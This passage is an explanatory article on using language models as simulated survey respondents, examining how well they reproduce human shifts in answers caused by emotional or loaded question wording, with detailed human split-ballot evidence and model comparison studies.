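# How language models standing in for survey respondents react to emotional wording in questions

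## Simulated respondents and how a wording effect is measured

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey question as a described person would. The model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, the kind that runs chat assistants such as ChatGPT. A researcher tells it that it is, say, a 45-year-old woman with a college degree who usually votes Republican, asks it a poll question and records the reply. Researchers average a few thousand such replies to estimate public opinion without interviewing anyone. They also call this silicon sampling.

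People's answers depend on how a question is worded, and emotional words can change them. For example, people may be more willing to cut "welfare" than "assistance to the poor", though the two terms cover much the same spending. A language model standing in for human respondents should therefore change its answers in the same direction and by about the same amount. Testing this requires a procedure for running the simulated survey and a measure of how much the wording changed the answers.

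### How a simulated survey runs

The method goes back to Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, published in *Political Analysis* in 2023. They used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model trained on internet text. Because internet users are not a representative sample of any electorate, they based their simulated respondents on real people from a survey that already had one. For each participant in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 waves of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, they turned up to ten recorded facts (race, age, party, church attendance and so on) into a first-person backstory. Then they had the model complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probability it gave each candidate. Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote in 2016 was 43.2% in the simulated sample and 47.7% among the real participants. In 2020 it was 47.2%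 in the simulated sample and 41.2% among the real participants.

In symbols, with V for an answer and B for a backstory, the estimate is

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

P(B), how common each kind of person is, comes from the human survey, and the model is used to estimate P(V | B), how that kind of person answers. Rewording a question changes only P(V | B), because the people stay the same, so a representative list of backstories doesn't prevent the model from reacting wrongly to a word. None of the paper's three studies compared two wordings of a question, although Argyle and colleagues suggested that researchers could use silicon samples to "pilot different question wording".

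Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, also took their list of people from real surveys. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, instead drew about 8,000 personas per model from a public dataset of invented Koreans whose sex, age and region follow official statistics. For each person on the list, the model receives a persona prompt, which tells it whom to answer as. One of Bang and colleagues' prompts begins "You are a 30-39 year-old White man living in the United States" and goes on to education, party and ideology. The model then receives an instruction to answer as this person would, the question, the numbered answer options, and a request for a single number.

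Researchers can read a model's answer in several ways. The simplest is to let the model reply once, which picks an option at random according to the probabilities the model gives each one. If the developer exposes those probabilities, a researcher can record them directly, as Bang and colleagues did for two open models, Qwen and Gemma. They sampled answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol because its probabilities were not available to them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, also tried a prompt that asks the model to write out a probability for each option. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive, in which the model replies in free text and software compares the reply with reference statements to produce a distribution over a rating scale.

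The last step is to average over the personas, and the way answers are read can distort the wording effect. Suppose an emotional word raises the probability of "agree" from 55% to 65% for every persona. Averaging the probabilities shows a 10-point shift, and so does averaging sampled replies, with some noise. But a researcher who scores each persona by its likelier option, as Argyle and colleagues did when they matched simulated votes to real ones, would see no shift, because "agree" was the likelier option both times. If the word instead raised the probability from 45% to 55%, that scoring would show every persona switching to "agree".

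Other settings matter too. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, examined four: the model, its temperature (how random the sampled replies are) or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and the strategy for sampling a scale. A fair comparison of two wordings holds all four fixed.

Simulated surveys are in demand mostly because they are cheap and fast. Chen and colleagues say that a conventional survey takes months and costs thousands of dollars, while a simulated one takes minutes. They describe product teams, marketers and policy analysts who already use simulated answers to make decisions. The polling analyst G. Elliott Morris names Aaru, a New York company, among the startups that sell "AI polls", and *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) reports on simulated focus groups for political campaigns. Established pollsters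 are warier. Courtney Kennedy, the Pew Research Center's vice president of methods, says in the center's *Q&A* on threats to polling that Pew interviews only real people. Pew has run simulations as an experiment, and in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and five Pew colleagues (2026) found that they estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

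### Split ballots and emotional wording

Survey researchers isolate the effect of a wording with a split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of the sample get different wordings of the same question. The questionnaire for Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey about AI, allows for this with a flag that randomly assigns each panelist to Form 1 or Form 2. Because the assignment is random, the two halves are alike in age, party and everything else, up to sampling error. If their average answers differ by more than sampling error can explain, and the forms are otherwise identical, the wording caused the difference.

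Each person normally gets only one version of the question, because someone who has just answered a question about "assistance to the poor" may notice the one about "welfare" and try to be consistent. A simulated respondent keeps no memory between separate calls, so a researcher can put both wordings to the same persona and compare the answers. The calls have to be separate. Kim and Cho, whose personas answered a whole questionnaire in one call, warn that the shared context exposes answers to order effects and pressure for consistency.

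A split ballot run on simulated respondents also needs to be run on people. Kim and Cho found that one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, underestimated how many Koreans watch short-form video, and that the size of the error depended on how they framed the item. Without human answers to both versions, researchers cannot tell whether the wording would have changed the public's answers as much as the model's.

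Three kinds of emotional wording come up in this research. The questions in the table are invented.

| Kind | What changes | Neutral version | Emotional version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded label | The name of the thing, which now carries approval or disapproval | Should the government spend more or less on assistance to the poor? | Should the government spend more or less on welfare? |
| Emotion term | A word in the question or answer options that names a feeling | How serious a problem is crime in your area? | How afraid are you of crime in your area? |
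| Emotional preamble | A sentence before or after the question, whose own wording stays the same | Should the city hire more police officers? | I feel sick with worry as I write this. Should the city hire more police officers? |

These wording changes differ in how well they isolate the effect of emotion. "Welfare" may bring other programmes to mind than "assistance to the poor" does, and respondents asked whether they are afraid of a problem are reporting something different from respondents asked how serious it is. The preamble in the table doesn't change the question or mention police or crime, so a change in meaning is a less likely explanation for a shift in the answers.

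Framing changes more than a single word, because it presents an issue through a chosen consideration or premise. For example, the political scientists Daniel Hopkins and Jonathan Mummolo showed people news frames on crime, terrorism, health care and economic stimulus and asked for their views on federal spending. Bang and colleagues repeated this experiment on simulated respondents. A news frame gives people something to think about, so a person who changes an answer after reading one may have been persuaded by its content. Framing experiments therefore provide only indirect evidence about emotional wording, though much of the evidence on simulated respondents comes from them.

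### Effect, ratio and difference

The wording effect, W, is the average answer under the emotional wording minus the average answer under the neutral one:

$$W = \bar{y}_{\text{emotional}} - \bar{y}_{\text{neutral}}$$

Computing it once for people and once for the model allows two comparisons, the effect ratio R and the difference D:

$$R = \frac{W_{\text{model}}}{W_{\text{human}}} \qquad\qquad D = W_{\text{model}} - W_{\text{human}}$$

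A ratio of 1 means the model reproduces the human effect. Above 1, the model exaggerates the effect; between 0 and 1, it understates the effect; and below 0, its answers shift in the opposite direction from people's.

Take an invented example. A pollster puts each version of a question to 1,000 people, and 62% agree under the emotional wording against 50% under the neutral one. The human effect is 12 points. Its 95% interval follows from the usual formula for two independent percentages,

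$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{1000} + \frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{1000}} \approx \pm 0.043$$

or about 4 points either way. A model then answers for 1,000 personas per version, and 71% and 41% of them agree. Its effect is 30 points, so the ratio is 2.5 and the difference is 18 points, plus or minus about 6.

Averaged over the two versions, people and the model both come to 56%. A check of overall agreement alone would therefore have rated this simulation as perfect, even though its wording effect was two and a half times too large. The reverse can also happen. A model with 82% and 70% would have a ratio of exactly 1 but be 20 points too high on both versions. Chen and colleagues found a comparable hidden error in real data. The models they tested matched overall distributions reasonably well, but on Americans' confidence in banks, a person's politics explained up to 67% of the variation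 in the models' answers, compared with about 1.5% in real answers.

The ratio is easy to read but sensitive to error in the human estimate. Even in the invented example, where the human effect is large and the sample decent, the human interval runs from about 8 to 16 points. With the model's effect held at 30 points, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.9. When the human effect is near zero, the ratio becomes meaningless. If people shift by 1 point, give or take 4, and the model shifts by 3, the ratio is 3, which looks worse than the invented example's 2.5 even though the two shifts differ by only 2 points. The true human effect might also be zero or slightly negative, which would make the ratio undefined or negative.

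*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) gives a real example from an experiment on how people revise their opinions. Human participants shifted by −0.43 under one wording of a statement and −0.36 under the other, a gap that was not statistically significant. Simulated participants run on Claude Opus 4.6 shifted by −0.50 and −0.13. Dividing the simulated gap by the human gap gives a ratio of about 5, which is nearly worthless as a measurement because noise could account for the entire human gap. The difference between the two gaps, 0.30 on the study's scale, is still meaningful. A report of a ratio should therefore also give the difference and its interval, especially since many human effects are small (the next section gives their sizes).

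The interval covers only sampling error, and a researcher can shrink the model's share of that error to almost nothing by running more personas. In the invented example, unlimited personas would narrow the interval around the difference from 6 points to about 4, but no further, because the human evidence is still limited to 1,000 people per version. Consistent results from the model also don't show that it is correct. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a research group's blog, summarises a study by Steffen Jahn and colleagues that generated 21 synthetic datasets alongside three weekly waves of a survey on meat alternatives. The simulated samples could become very consistent with one another without becoming equally good at reproducing people's answers.

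On rating scales with more than two options, researchers often express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread. Simulated answers tend to bunch together, so dividing a model's effect by the model's own standard deviation would inflate it. Bang and colleagues divided both model and human effects by the human standard deviation. A correlation cannot replace the ratio of model to human effects, because it stays the same when every model effect is multiplied by the same positive number. In their results for the framing experiment, Qwen's effects correlated with the human ones at 0.85, even though the average effect of a frame on its own topic was 0.64 standard deviations for Qwen and 0.10 for people.

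The two averages behind an effect help in interpreting it. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120B had to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, described once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses. With no persona and no mention of the classic experiment's name, it took the sure outcome almost every time under both descriptions. The effect was near zero, but a rate already close to 100% has almost no room to rise. The same effect would be better evidence that the wording made no difference if the model had taken the sure outcome about half the time under both descriptions.

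### Three views of what models do

The most favourable view is that models reproduce human wording effects because they have learned from human text how people react to words. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, doubts that simulated answers measure opinion at all, but still calls the models excellent at prediction. The framing results of Bang and colleagues support a second view, that models' answers usually shift in the same direction as people's but too far. A third view is that models' answers stay the same when people's shift, or shift when people's stay the same or shift the other way.

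## What emotional wording does to human answers

To choose among these views, researchers need to know how much emotional wording shifts people's answers. In published experiments, the shift ranges from zero to more than 40 percentage points, and its size is hard to guess from the words alone. A model that reacted strongly to every loaded word, or didn't react to any, would be a poor stand-in for human respondents.

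### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The best-measured case comes from the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults by NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. Interviewers name national problems and ask whether the country is spending too much money on each, too little, or about the right amount. Since 1984 the survey has used a split ballot for eleven of these items, giving different respondents different wordings. For one item, some hear "welfare" and others hear "assistance to the poor".

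*That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987), by Tom W. Smith, reports results from a survey he co-directed. In 1985, 19.3% of the people asked about "welfare" said the country was spending too little on it, compared with 64.7% of those asked about "assistance to the poor". Each group had more than 700 people. Other pollsters had been getting similar results for years. In 1968, 61% of Americans wanted the government to do more for "the poor", while 32% wanted it to do more for "people on welfare". Across the surveys Smith collected, the gap averaged 39 points.

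The effect has also lasted. *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) pooled fifteen rounds of the survey, with about 29,300 respondents. "Welfare" lowered the share answering "too little" by 43.7 points on average, and the yearly gap was always between 38 and 47 points. With samples of that size, the sampling error is about 1 point either way, so it adds little uncertainty to an effect ratio that uses this figure as its denominator.

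All but one of the other ten pairs had much smaller effects. Each gap below is the percentage answering "too little" under the standard wording minus the percentage under the alternative, averaged over 1984–2004.

| Standard wording | Alternative wording | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | −43.7 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | +26.3 |
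| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | +10.2 |
| Improving the condition of Blacks | Assistance to Blacks | +7.0 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | +6.4 |
| Improving the nation's education system | Education | −4.0 |
| Improving and protecting the environment | The environment | −1.3 |
| Improving and protecting the nation's health | Health | +1.0 |
| The military, armaments and defense | National defense | −0.7 |
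| Foreign aid | Assistance to other countries | +0.3 |
| Space exploration program | Space exploration | +0.1 |

(Smith's text gives the education gap a plus sign and puts foreign aid at −0.7, but the yearly figures support the numbers shown here.)

The median absolute gap is 4 points. For space and defence, the gap is too small to distinguish from zero even with 29,000 respondents. The direction of the gap is as hard to predict as its size. "Welfare" puts people off, but foreign aid is about equally popular under either name, even though the alternative wording replaces both terms with "assistance to" somebody. "Assistance to big cities" is much less popular than the standard wording.

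Emotion can't explain all of these effects, because some of the wordings also change the question's meaning. "Solving the problems of the big cities" implies a result that "assistance to big cities" doesn't, and "halting the rising crime rate" implies that crime is rising. "Caring for the poor", a third wording used only in 1984, comes closest to changing only the tone. Kenneth Rasinski, in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, found that 69.6% of people answered "too little" for "caring for the poor" and 64.1% for "assistance to the poor". With about 450 people per version, the margin of error on that gap is about 6 points. However, Rasinski's statistical model, which compared "too little" with "about right" answers, found a significant difference. The warmer wording added perhaps 5 points, while replacing "welfare" with "assistance to the poor" added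 about 40 in the same survey.

The size of an effect can also depend on the year. The crime gap was 16.7 points in 1987 and 4.6 in 2004. Smith suggests that crime fell so much in the 1990s that more people noticed the word "rising" was false, but he had no easy way to test this. The drug gap was 16.5 points in 1984, disappeared in 1990 and 1991, and then settled at around 6. Each yearly figure has several points of sampling error, but the choice of year can still determine whether a model seems to react less or more than people do. If a model's answers shifted by 10 points on the crime pair, its effect ratio would be 0.6 against the 1987 survey and 2.2 against the 2004 one.

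### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1941 Donald Rugg published a split-ballot experiment that changed one verb in a survey question. Half the sample answered "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half answered the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Refusing to allow a speech amounts to forbidding it, so the share saying "no" to the first question should match the share saying "yes" to the second. But 75% would not allow such speeches, while only 54% would forbid them, according to Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?*

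Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, give Rugg's figures as 62% and 46%, a gap of 16 points. The other version has higher percentages, 21 points apart, and the two are consistent if the higher percentages leave out people with no opinion. A researcher whose simulated survey makes the model choose between "yes" and "no" should compare the model's gap with the 21-point gap.

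Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in a project that tested thirteen psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Its effect was one of the ten that replicated consistently. These were convenience samples, often of students, but they covered several countries and languages.

The gap between "forbid" and "not allow" varies with the topic. In a New Zealand survey in 1989, 13% agreed that the law should allow public speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that the law should forbid them. In that year's General Social Survey, 19% of Americans said the law should forbid marriages between Black and white people, and 32% said it should not allow them. The wording made little difference when the same survey asked about a speech by an admitted communist, which 34% would forbid and 35% would not allow. Frankovic reports all three results and describes double-digit differences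 as the exception in wording experiments.

An approving word can shift answers too, though usually by less. In a 1974 telephone survey, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about a person who wanted to make a speech against churches and religion. One version asked whether the person should "be allowed to speak", and the other whether the person should "be allowed the freedom to speak". Mentioning freedom raised agreement from 65.8% to 71.7%. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated this experiment with 23,370 people in eleven countries, using probability samples, which recruit people at random from the whole population.

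The word raised agreement by 2.8 points in the United States, 3.5 in Canada, 4.1 in the Netherlands and 5.8 in Taiwan. In two German samples, it raised agreement by 4.3 and 8.0 points. In France, the United Kingdom, Iceland, Denmark, Sweden and Norway, the effect ranged from −0.9 to 1.9 points, and none of these effects was statistically significant.

Silber and colleagues argue that adding the word "freedom" has more effect where people value freedom more, and they found this pattern in the eight countries with survey data on values. As a second test, they compared countries whose national anthems mention freedom, where the effect averaged 3.8 points, with the rest, where it averaged 0.2. Eight or eleven countries is a small sample for this conclusion, and Swedes barely reacted even though their anthem mentions freedom. There was also little room for an increase, because 79% to 94% of people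 would allow the speech without the extra word. Even so, a model standing in for a Norwegian is probably wrong if it reacts to "freedom" as an American would.

### Asking for feelings

None of these experiments asked people to report an emotion. Asking about emotions adds a further difficulty, because people may answer differently about what they feel and what they think. Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987) set out to test this in *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*, using feedback that people received about themselves. They predicted that people's thoughts about the feedback would depend on whether it fitted their view of themselves, and their feelings on whether it was flattering.

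Ayduk and colleagues, discussing later research on the same question, describe a pattern much like that prediction and offer two possible reasons. People may report the feeling they believe they ought to have, such as happiness after a success. Or they may be unaware of their emotional reactions and so unable to report them. Either way, "How do you feel about your work?" and "What do you think of your work?" could draw different answers from the same person. This research compares different kinds of reaction, so measuring the verb's effect would require a split ballot that swaps "feel" for "think".

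Swapping one emotion word for another may also change how strong a feeling has to be before a respondent says yes. Suppose a pollster asks half a sample whether they are "concerned" about AI and the other half whether they are "worried". Someone slightly uneasy might say yes to the first question and no to the second. The pollster would then find fewer worried people than concerned ones, even if the two halves felt the same. A model could reproduce that gap by learning how strong each word is, without learning how the question makes people feel.

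### Wordings that make no difference

*Null effects of framing welcoming ordinances* describes an experiment on immigration, a topic where large effects might seem likely because feelings run high. The online experiment, run in February 2022, measured support for three rules among 1,444 adults in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The rules would limit police involvement in immigration enforcement, for example by forbidding officers to ask about immigration status. One group read that the rules were meant to encourage immigrants to cooperate with the police. Another read that they showed a commitment to including people from all parts of the world. A third read no justification.

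Neither justification detectably changed the answers. Compared with no justification, the police version raised support by 0.05 standard deviations and the inclusion version lowered it by 0.02, with standard errors of about 0.06. Inattention probably doesn't explain this, because Republicans scored almost a full standard deviation below Democrats, as expected if people had read the questions. But the result doesn't rule out an effect as small as the 0.10 standard deviations that Bang and colleagues reported for people reading news frames. The experiment also varied the purpose of a policy, so it doesn't show what happens when a pollster replaces "undocumented" immigrants with "illegal" ones.

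Older framing experiments gave mixed results as well. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (1990), the political scientist John Zaller reframed questions on four issues and found shifts in support on two of them. Using the same 1989 pilot survey, Kinder and Nelson compared questions that mentioned rival arguments with versions that left them out. The arguments made it easier for people to express an opinion, but the opinions were generally no more extreme.

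Pollsters sometimes find no wording effect in routine work too. CBS News and *The New York Times* tested whether calling a candidate "Hillary Clinton" or "Hillary Rodham Clinton" changed answers, and Frankovic reports that it made no difference in recent experiments. Early in the Iraq war, more Americans said the war had been worth the cost when the question mentioned "removing Saddam Hussein from power" than when it mentioned "the result of the war". In later polls, the difference was small or absent.

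Null results like these are probably more common than the published record suggests. *Null effects of framing welcoming ordinances* points to the "file drawer" problem, in which studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. If researchers test simulated respondents only on famous wording effects, they won't find out whether the models' answers also stay the same when a change in wording doesn't affect people's answers.

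### Why a word changes an answer

One explanation is that the new word changes what the question is about. Smith suggests that "welfare" brings to mind wasteful programmes and undeserving recipients, while "the poor" brings to mind people in real need. Respondents would then be judging two different things, and could consistently want more spending on one and less on the other.

A common theory held that "welfare" was a code word for race. Smith tested this by checking how closely racial attitudes were linked to answers under each label. People with more tolerant racial attitudes did favour more spending, but the link was about equally strong for both labels. In 1984 the correlation was 0.23 for "welfare" and 0.24 for "assistance to the poor", where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Racial attitudes therefore matter to opinions on both questions but don't seem to explain the gap between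 them.

In 1984, people who opposed more spending on "welfare" were more likely than others to call their own taxes too high, while people who opposed more spending on "the poor" were slightly less likely to. Smith took this as a sign that "welfare" raises worries about cost and waste. The evidence is indirect, because the survey had no question about government waste. The link between tax views and opposition to "welfare" spending also disappeared in 1985.

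Rasinski extended the argument to the other pairs. "Law enforcement" may remind people of parking tickets and corruption as well as safety, whereas "halting crime" suggests only a safer society. Rasinski admits that this is an interpretation, since participants did not report what they had been thinking of, and recommends asking them.

A related explanation is that wording can affect which thoughts people draw on without changing what the question means. Most people have several thoughts about an issue, some of them in conflict, and they answer from whichever come to mind first. If so, wording should matter most on issues that people have rarely thought about, since they have little else to go on. That prediction failed in the Cook County experiment, which was a fair test because few residents were likely to have thought much about the rules.

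The third explanation is that the word itself arouses feeling. There is some evidence that "welfare" does. The American National Election Studies asked people how warmly they felt towards various groups on a scale from 0 to 100, and Smith calculated that "people on welfare" scored 19.5 degrees lower than "poor people" on average. But the low score could result from what people believe about welfare recipients, so it doesn't show that feeling came first. Relabelling the American estate tax as the "death tax" has the same ambiguity. The Shanker Institute's *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?* notes that the new name provokes outrage and also hides the fact that the tax falls mainly on the very wealthy. Experiments can separate feeling from meaning more cleanly by making people sad or angry before asking a question whose wording stays the same.

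The gap between "forbid" and "allow" answers can be explained without any change in people's attitudes. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, attribute it to people who don't care either way. Suppose that 40% of people want a speech banned, 40% want it permitted and 20% are indifferent. The indifferent people see no reason to forbid or endorse the speech, so they answer "no" to both questions. As a result, 60% of respondents would not allow the speech but only 40% would forbid it, a 20-point gap close to Rugg's. Hippler and Schwarz supported this account with four experiments on 1,008 German adults.

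Bregje Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, also attributes the effect to how people turn their attitudes into answers. In these experiments, people with similar attitudes chose between "yes" and "no" differently depending on whether the question used "forbid" or "allow". "Yes, forbid it" may sound more extreme than "no, don't allow it", so people would need a stronger opinion to choose it.

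Rugg's explanation was closer to the first of the three. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* quotes Rugg as writing that "forbid" makes "the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent".

"Forbid" seems to carry more emotion than "allow". *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* cites ratings of Polish words in which "forbid" was negative and somewhat arousing, while "allow" was slightly positive and calmer. In three experiments with a total of 655 people, participants read arguments for and against genetically modified crops, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. Those considering whether to forbid something judged the arguments more even-handedly and changed their opinions more than those considering whether to allow it. The proposed reason is that "forbid" makes people cautious, much as fear does. However, the experiments tested how people respond to arguments, which most poll questions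 don't include.

These explanations predict different results for simulated respondents. If indifferent people produce the forbid/allow gap, a model can reproduce it only if some of its personas lack a firm opinion. A model that gives every persona a definite view on the speech would show almost no gap, even if it processed the word "forbid" correctly.

### Whose answers shift most

Survey researchers long assumed that wording mainly sways people with little education or no settled views. The explanation from indifference supports the part about settled views, but the evidence on education is much less clear.

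In the countries where the word "freedom" had an effect, Silber and colleagues found that the effect was about 3 points weaker among highly educated people than among everyone else. They suggest that educated respondents think of free speech without the reminder. The welfare experiment showed a similar pattern in 1986. The gap between the two labels was 46.5 points among high school graduates and 33.8 among people who had attended college, based on the percentages in Rasinski's report.

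Other items in the same survey did not follow this pattern. In 1984, the wording of the cities question shifted answers by 33 points among people with some college education and by 19 among those who had not finished high school. The wording of the crime question that year shifted answers by about 21 points among both college-educated people and those without a high school diploma, but by only 3 among the high school graduates in between. Rasinski concludes that education doesn't protect people from wording effects. One reason may be that better-educated people notice distinctions that others miss.

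On some topics, the effect of wording varies with respondents' politics. In 1985, 67.9% of conservatives said the country was spending too little on "dealing with drug addiction", but only 43.9% said so about "drug rehabilitation". Moderates answered almost the same way to both, at 65.5% and 64.0%. A later study that Smith cites also found that the drug wording affected conservative groups more. On spending for Black Americans, the wording "assistance to Blacks" raised the share of conservatives answering "too much" by 14 points and the share of moderates by about 8. In Cook County, however, neither justification significantly changed the answers of Republicans or Democrats.

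Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Rasinski compared groups by education, ideology and sex on up to fifteen items in each of three years, and most of the differences appeared in only one year. One difference that recurred was between men and women on welfare. In 1985 the label changed answers by 49 points among men and 42 among women, mainly because women were less hostile to "welfare".

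The welfare effect reaches nearly everyone. In *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, Jeong and Namkoong (2020) analysed 20,783 responses from 1986 to 2010, looking at the share of people who said the country was spending too much. They used 22 characteristics, including party, education, age and racial attitudes, to find the people whose answers depended least on the label, rather than comparing groups chosen in advance. Even in the least affected fifth of the sample, "welfare" had a significant effect. By contrast, an apparent effect of Medicaid enrolment on doctor visits, also tested in the paper, was no longer significant in the least affected 80%. A simulation of the welfare experiment should therefore show the effect across all kinds of personas, and one that produced it only among Republicans would be wrong even if the average were right.

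For most other wordings, the human data on subgroups are a weaker guide. A split ballot randomizes the wording but not respondents' education or party. *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects* (Bansak, 2018) explains that if a treatment has a larger effect in one group, another trait common in that group may be responsible. College graduates, for example, differ from other people in income, age and much else. A researcher can change only "high school" to "college" in a persona prompt, but no human survey has made that comparison. The fairer test is to give the model all the facts about real respondents and then compare the same groups in the human and model answers.

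## The case that models reproduce human wording effects

Language models learn from text written by people, who react to loaded words when they write as well as when they answer surveys. An article about "welfare" may go on to discuss fraud, dependency and taxes, while one about "the poor" may discuss hunger and rent. A model has to learn these associations to predict text well. So when a researcher has it answer as a 60-year-old Republican, asking about spending on "welfare" should make the answer "too much" more likely than asking about spending on "assistance to the poor" does.

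Argyle and colleagues call this idea "algorithmic fidelity". They argue that a model contains many patterns of association, each typical of a different group, and that a good backstory selects the right one. If so, a model could reproduce differences between groups as well as the average effect. For example, simulated conservatives would react more strongly than simulated moderates to "drug rehabilitation". TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* reports a similar argument about personality. GPT-4 predicted people's average answers to a questionnaire, and the proposed reason is that language reflects people's traits.

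A model can reproduce these effects without feeling anything, as long as the probabilities it gives to each answer change with the wording as people's answers do. Some effects should be easier to learn from text than others. If "welfare" lowers support because it brings waste to mind, a model can learn that connection from the many texts that contain it. The gap between "forbid" and "not allow" should be harder to learn, because it seems to depend on people who don't care either way, and they probably write little about the topic.

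### A test on 70 survey experiments

In July 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer published in *Nature* a large test of whether models can predict experimental effects. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants in total. All 70 were preregistered, meaning that the researchers who ran them recorded their plans before collecting data. This makes it harder to run many analyses and report only the ones that worked.

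Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, a description of a hypothetical American, the text that participants in one condition of an experiment had read, and the survey question. They asked the model to estimate how that person would respond, and repeated this for a representative sample of descriptions in each condition. They calculated the predicted effect by subtracting the average simulated answer in one condition from the average in another, as with the wording effect W. They could then compare their predictions with the real experiments' results.

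The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. An earlier version of the *Nature* paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Steve Bickley, an academic at Queensland University of Technology who wrote about the *Nature* paper, says GPT-4's predictions were around twice the real size, an effect ratio of about 2.

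Pooled forecasts from people predicting the same results were about as accurate as GPT-4's. This is a demanding comparison, because averaging many guesses cancels out some individual mistakes. The 2024 version described the model as equalling or surpassing human forecasters, so the final claim is a little more modest. Bickley also notes that combining the model's predictions with the human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. That can happen only if the two make partly different mistakes, so GPT-4 wasn't just duplicating what human forecasters already knew.

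A model might also do well because it had read the results. Ashokkumar and colleagues could check this because GPT-4's training data end before many of the 70 studies came out. For studies that were not yet public by that date, the correlation remained high, and in the 2024 version it was 0.90, above the figure for the whole archive. Memory of those results can't explain this, although a new study may still resemble older ones the model has read about. Leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, also produced high correlations, so the finding doesn't depend on one company's model.

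GPT-4's predictions had lower correlations with the results in a second archive, of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, than in the main archive, though the correlations were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A megastudy tests many interventions at once, usually against the same outcome. One possible reason for the lower correlations is that the interventions in a megastudy all have the same goal, so their effects may be similar in size and hard to rank. Many wording effects would be hard to rank for the same reason, since nine of the eleven gaps in the General Social Survey are about 10 points or less.

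Accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups, though Bickley reports that it was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples. Pew found that simulations had especially large errors for Republicans, but it checked whether simulated answers matched each group's opinions. Ashokkumar and colleagues checked whether simulated answers predicted changes in a group's answers. Both findings can be true, because a model could place Republicans too far to the right in both conditions of an experiment and still get the difference between the conditions right.

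The archive is weaker evidence about emotional wording than about experimental effects in general. Much of what participants read was a message that might persuade or inform them, which is closer to framing than to replacing "assistance to the poor" with "welfare". The headline correlation also pools all the effects, so it could be high even if GPT-4 predicted a small group of them poorly. Suppose a twentieth of the archive, about 23 effects, came from changing a single word, and GPT-4 predicted those no better than chance. If the correlation for all the other effects was 0.90, the overall correlation would still be about 0.86, provided that both groups had the same average and spread.

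### Simulations of particular experiments

*AI as Respondent* (Peng, Aassve and Cavalli, 2026), a study of family ideals, comes closer to testing how models react to approving words. It used factorial surveys, in which people rate short descriptions of invented families. The descriptions vary several features at once, such as income and how well the family communicates, so researchers can estimate how much each feature changes the rating. The human data came from 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States. Peng and colleagues gave the same descriptions and rating instructions to GPT-4, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek, a Chinese model that they ran in both English and Chinese. They built the models' personas from the profiles of real respondents.

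The models broadly reproduced the direction and rank order of the human effects. Like people, they gave higher ratings to families with better communication, more respect in the community and higher incomes. But they overvalued harmonious relationships and respect, a pattern Peng and colleagues call "normative inflation". A model that gives too much weight to socially approved qualities might also react too strongly to words that carry approval. The study can't confirm this because the families it described differed in substance, not just in wording.

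The models' ratings also varied much less than people's, with a variance of 1.1 to 2.1 compared with 2.4 to 2.6. With a model variance of 1.1 and a human variance of 2.5, dividing each effect by the standard deviation of the ratings it came from would inflate the ratio of model to human effects by a factor of about 1.5. Differences between groups were also smaller in the simulations, which missed a difference between men's and women's answers. This counts against the stronger claim that a backstory makes a model react as a person with that backstory would.

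Wu, Xi and Xie (2025), in *LLM Survey Framework*, tested how simulated consumers revise their inflation expectations. They reran a trial that had surveyed people in ten waves between 2018 and 2023. In each wave, some participants learned the recent inflation rate, the inflation target of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), or the Federal Reserve's forecast. For the simulation, Wu and colleagues took 200 personas from a real consumer survey and had GPT-4.1 explain each persona's reasoning before giving a number. Each response cost about half a cent, which they estimated was a thousandth of the cost of a standard online survey.

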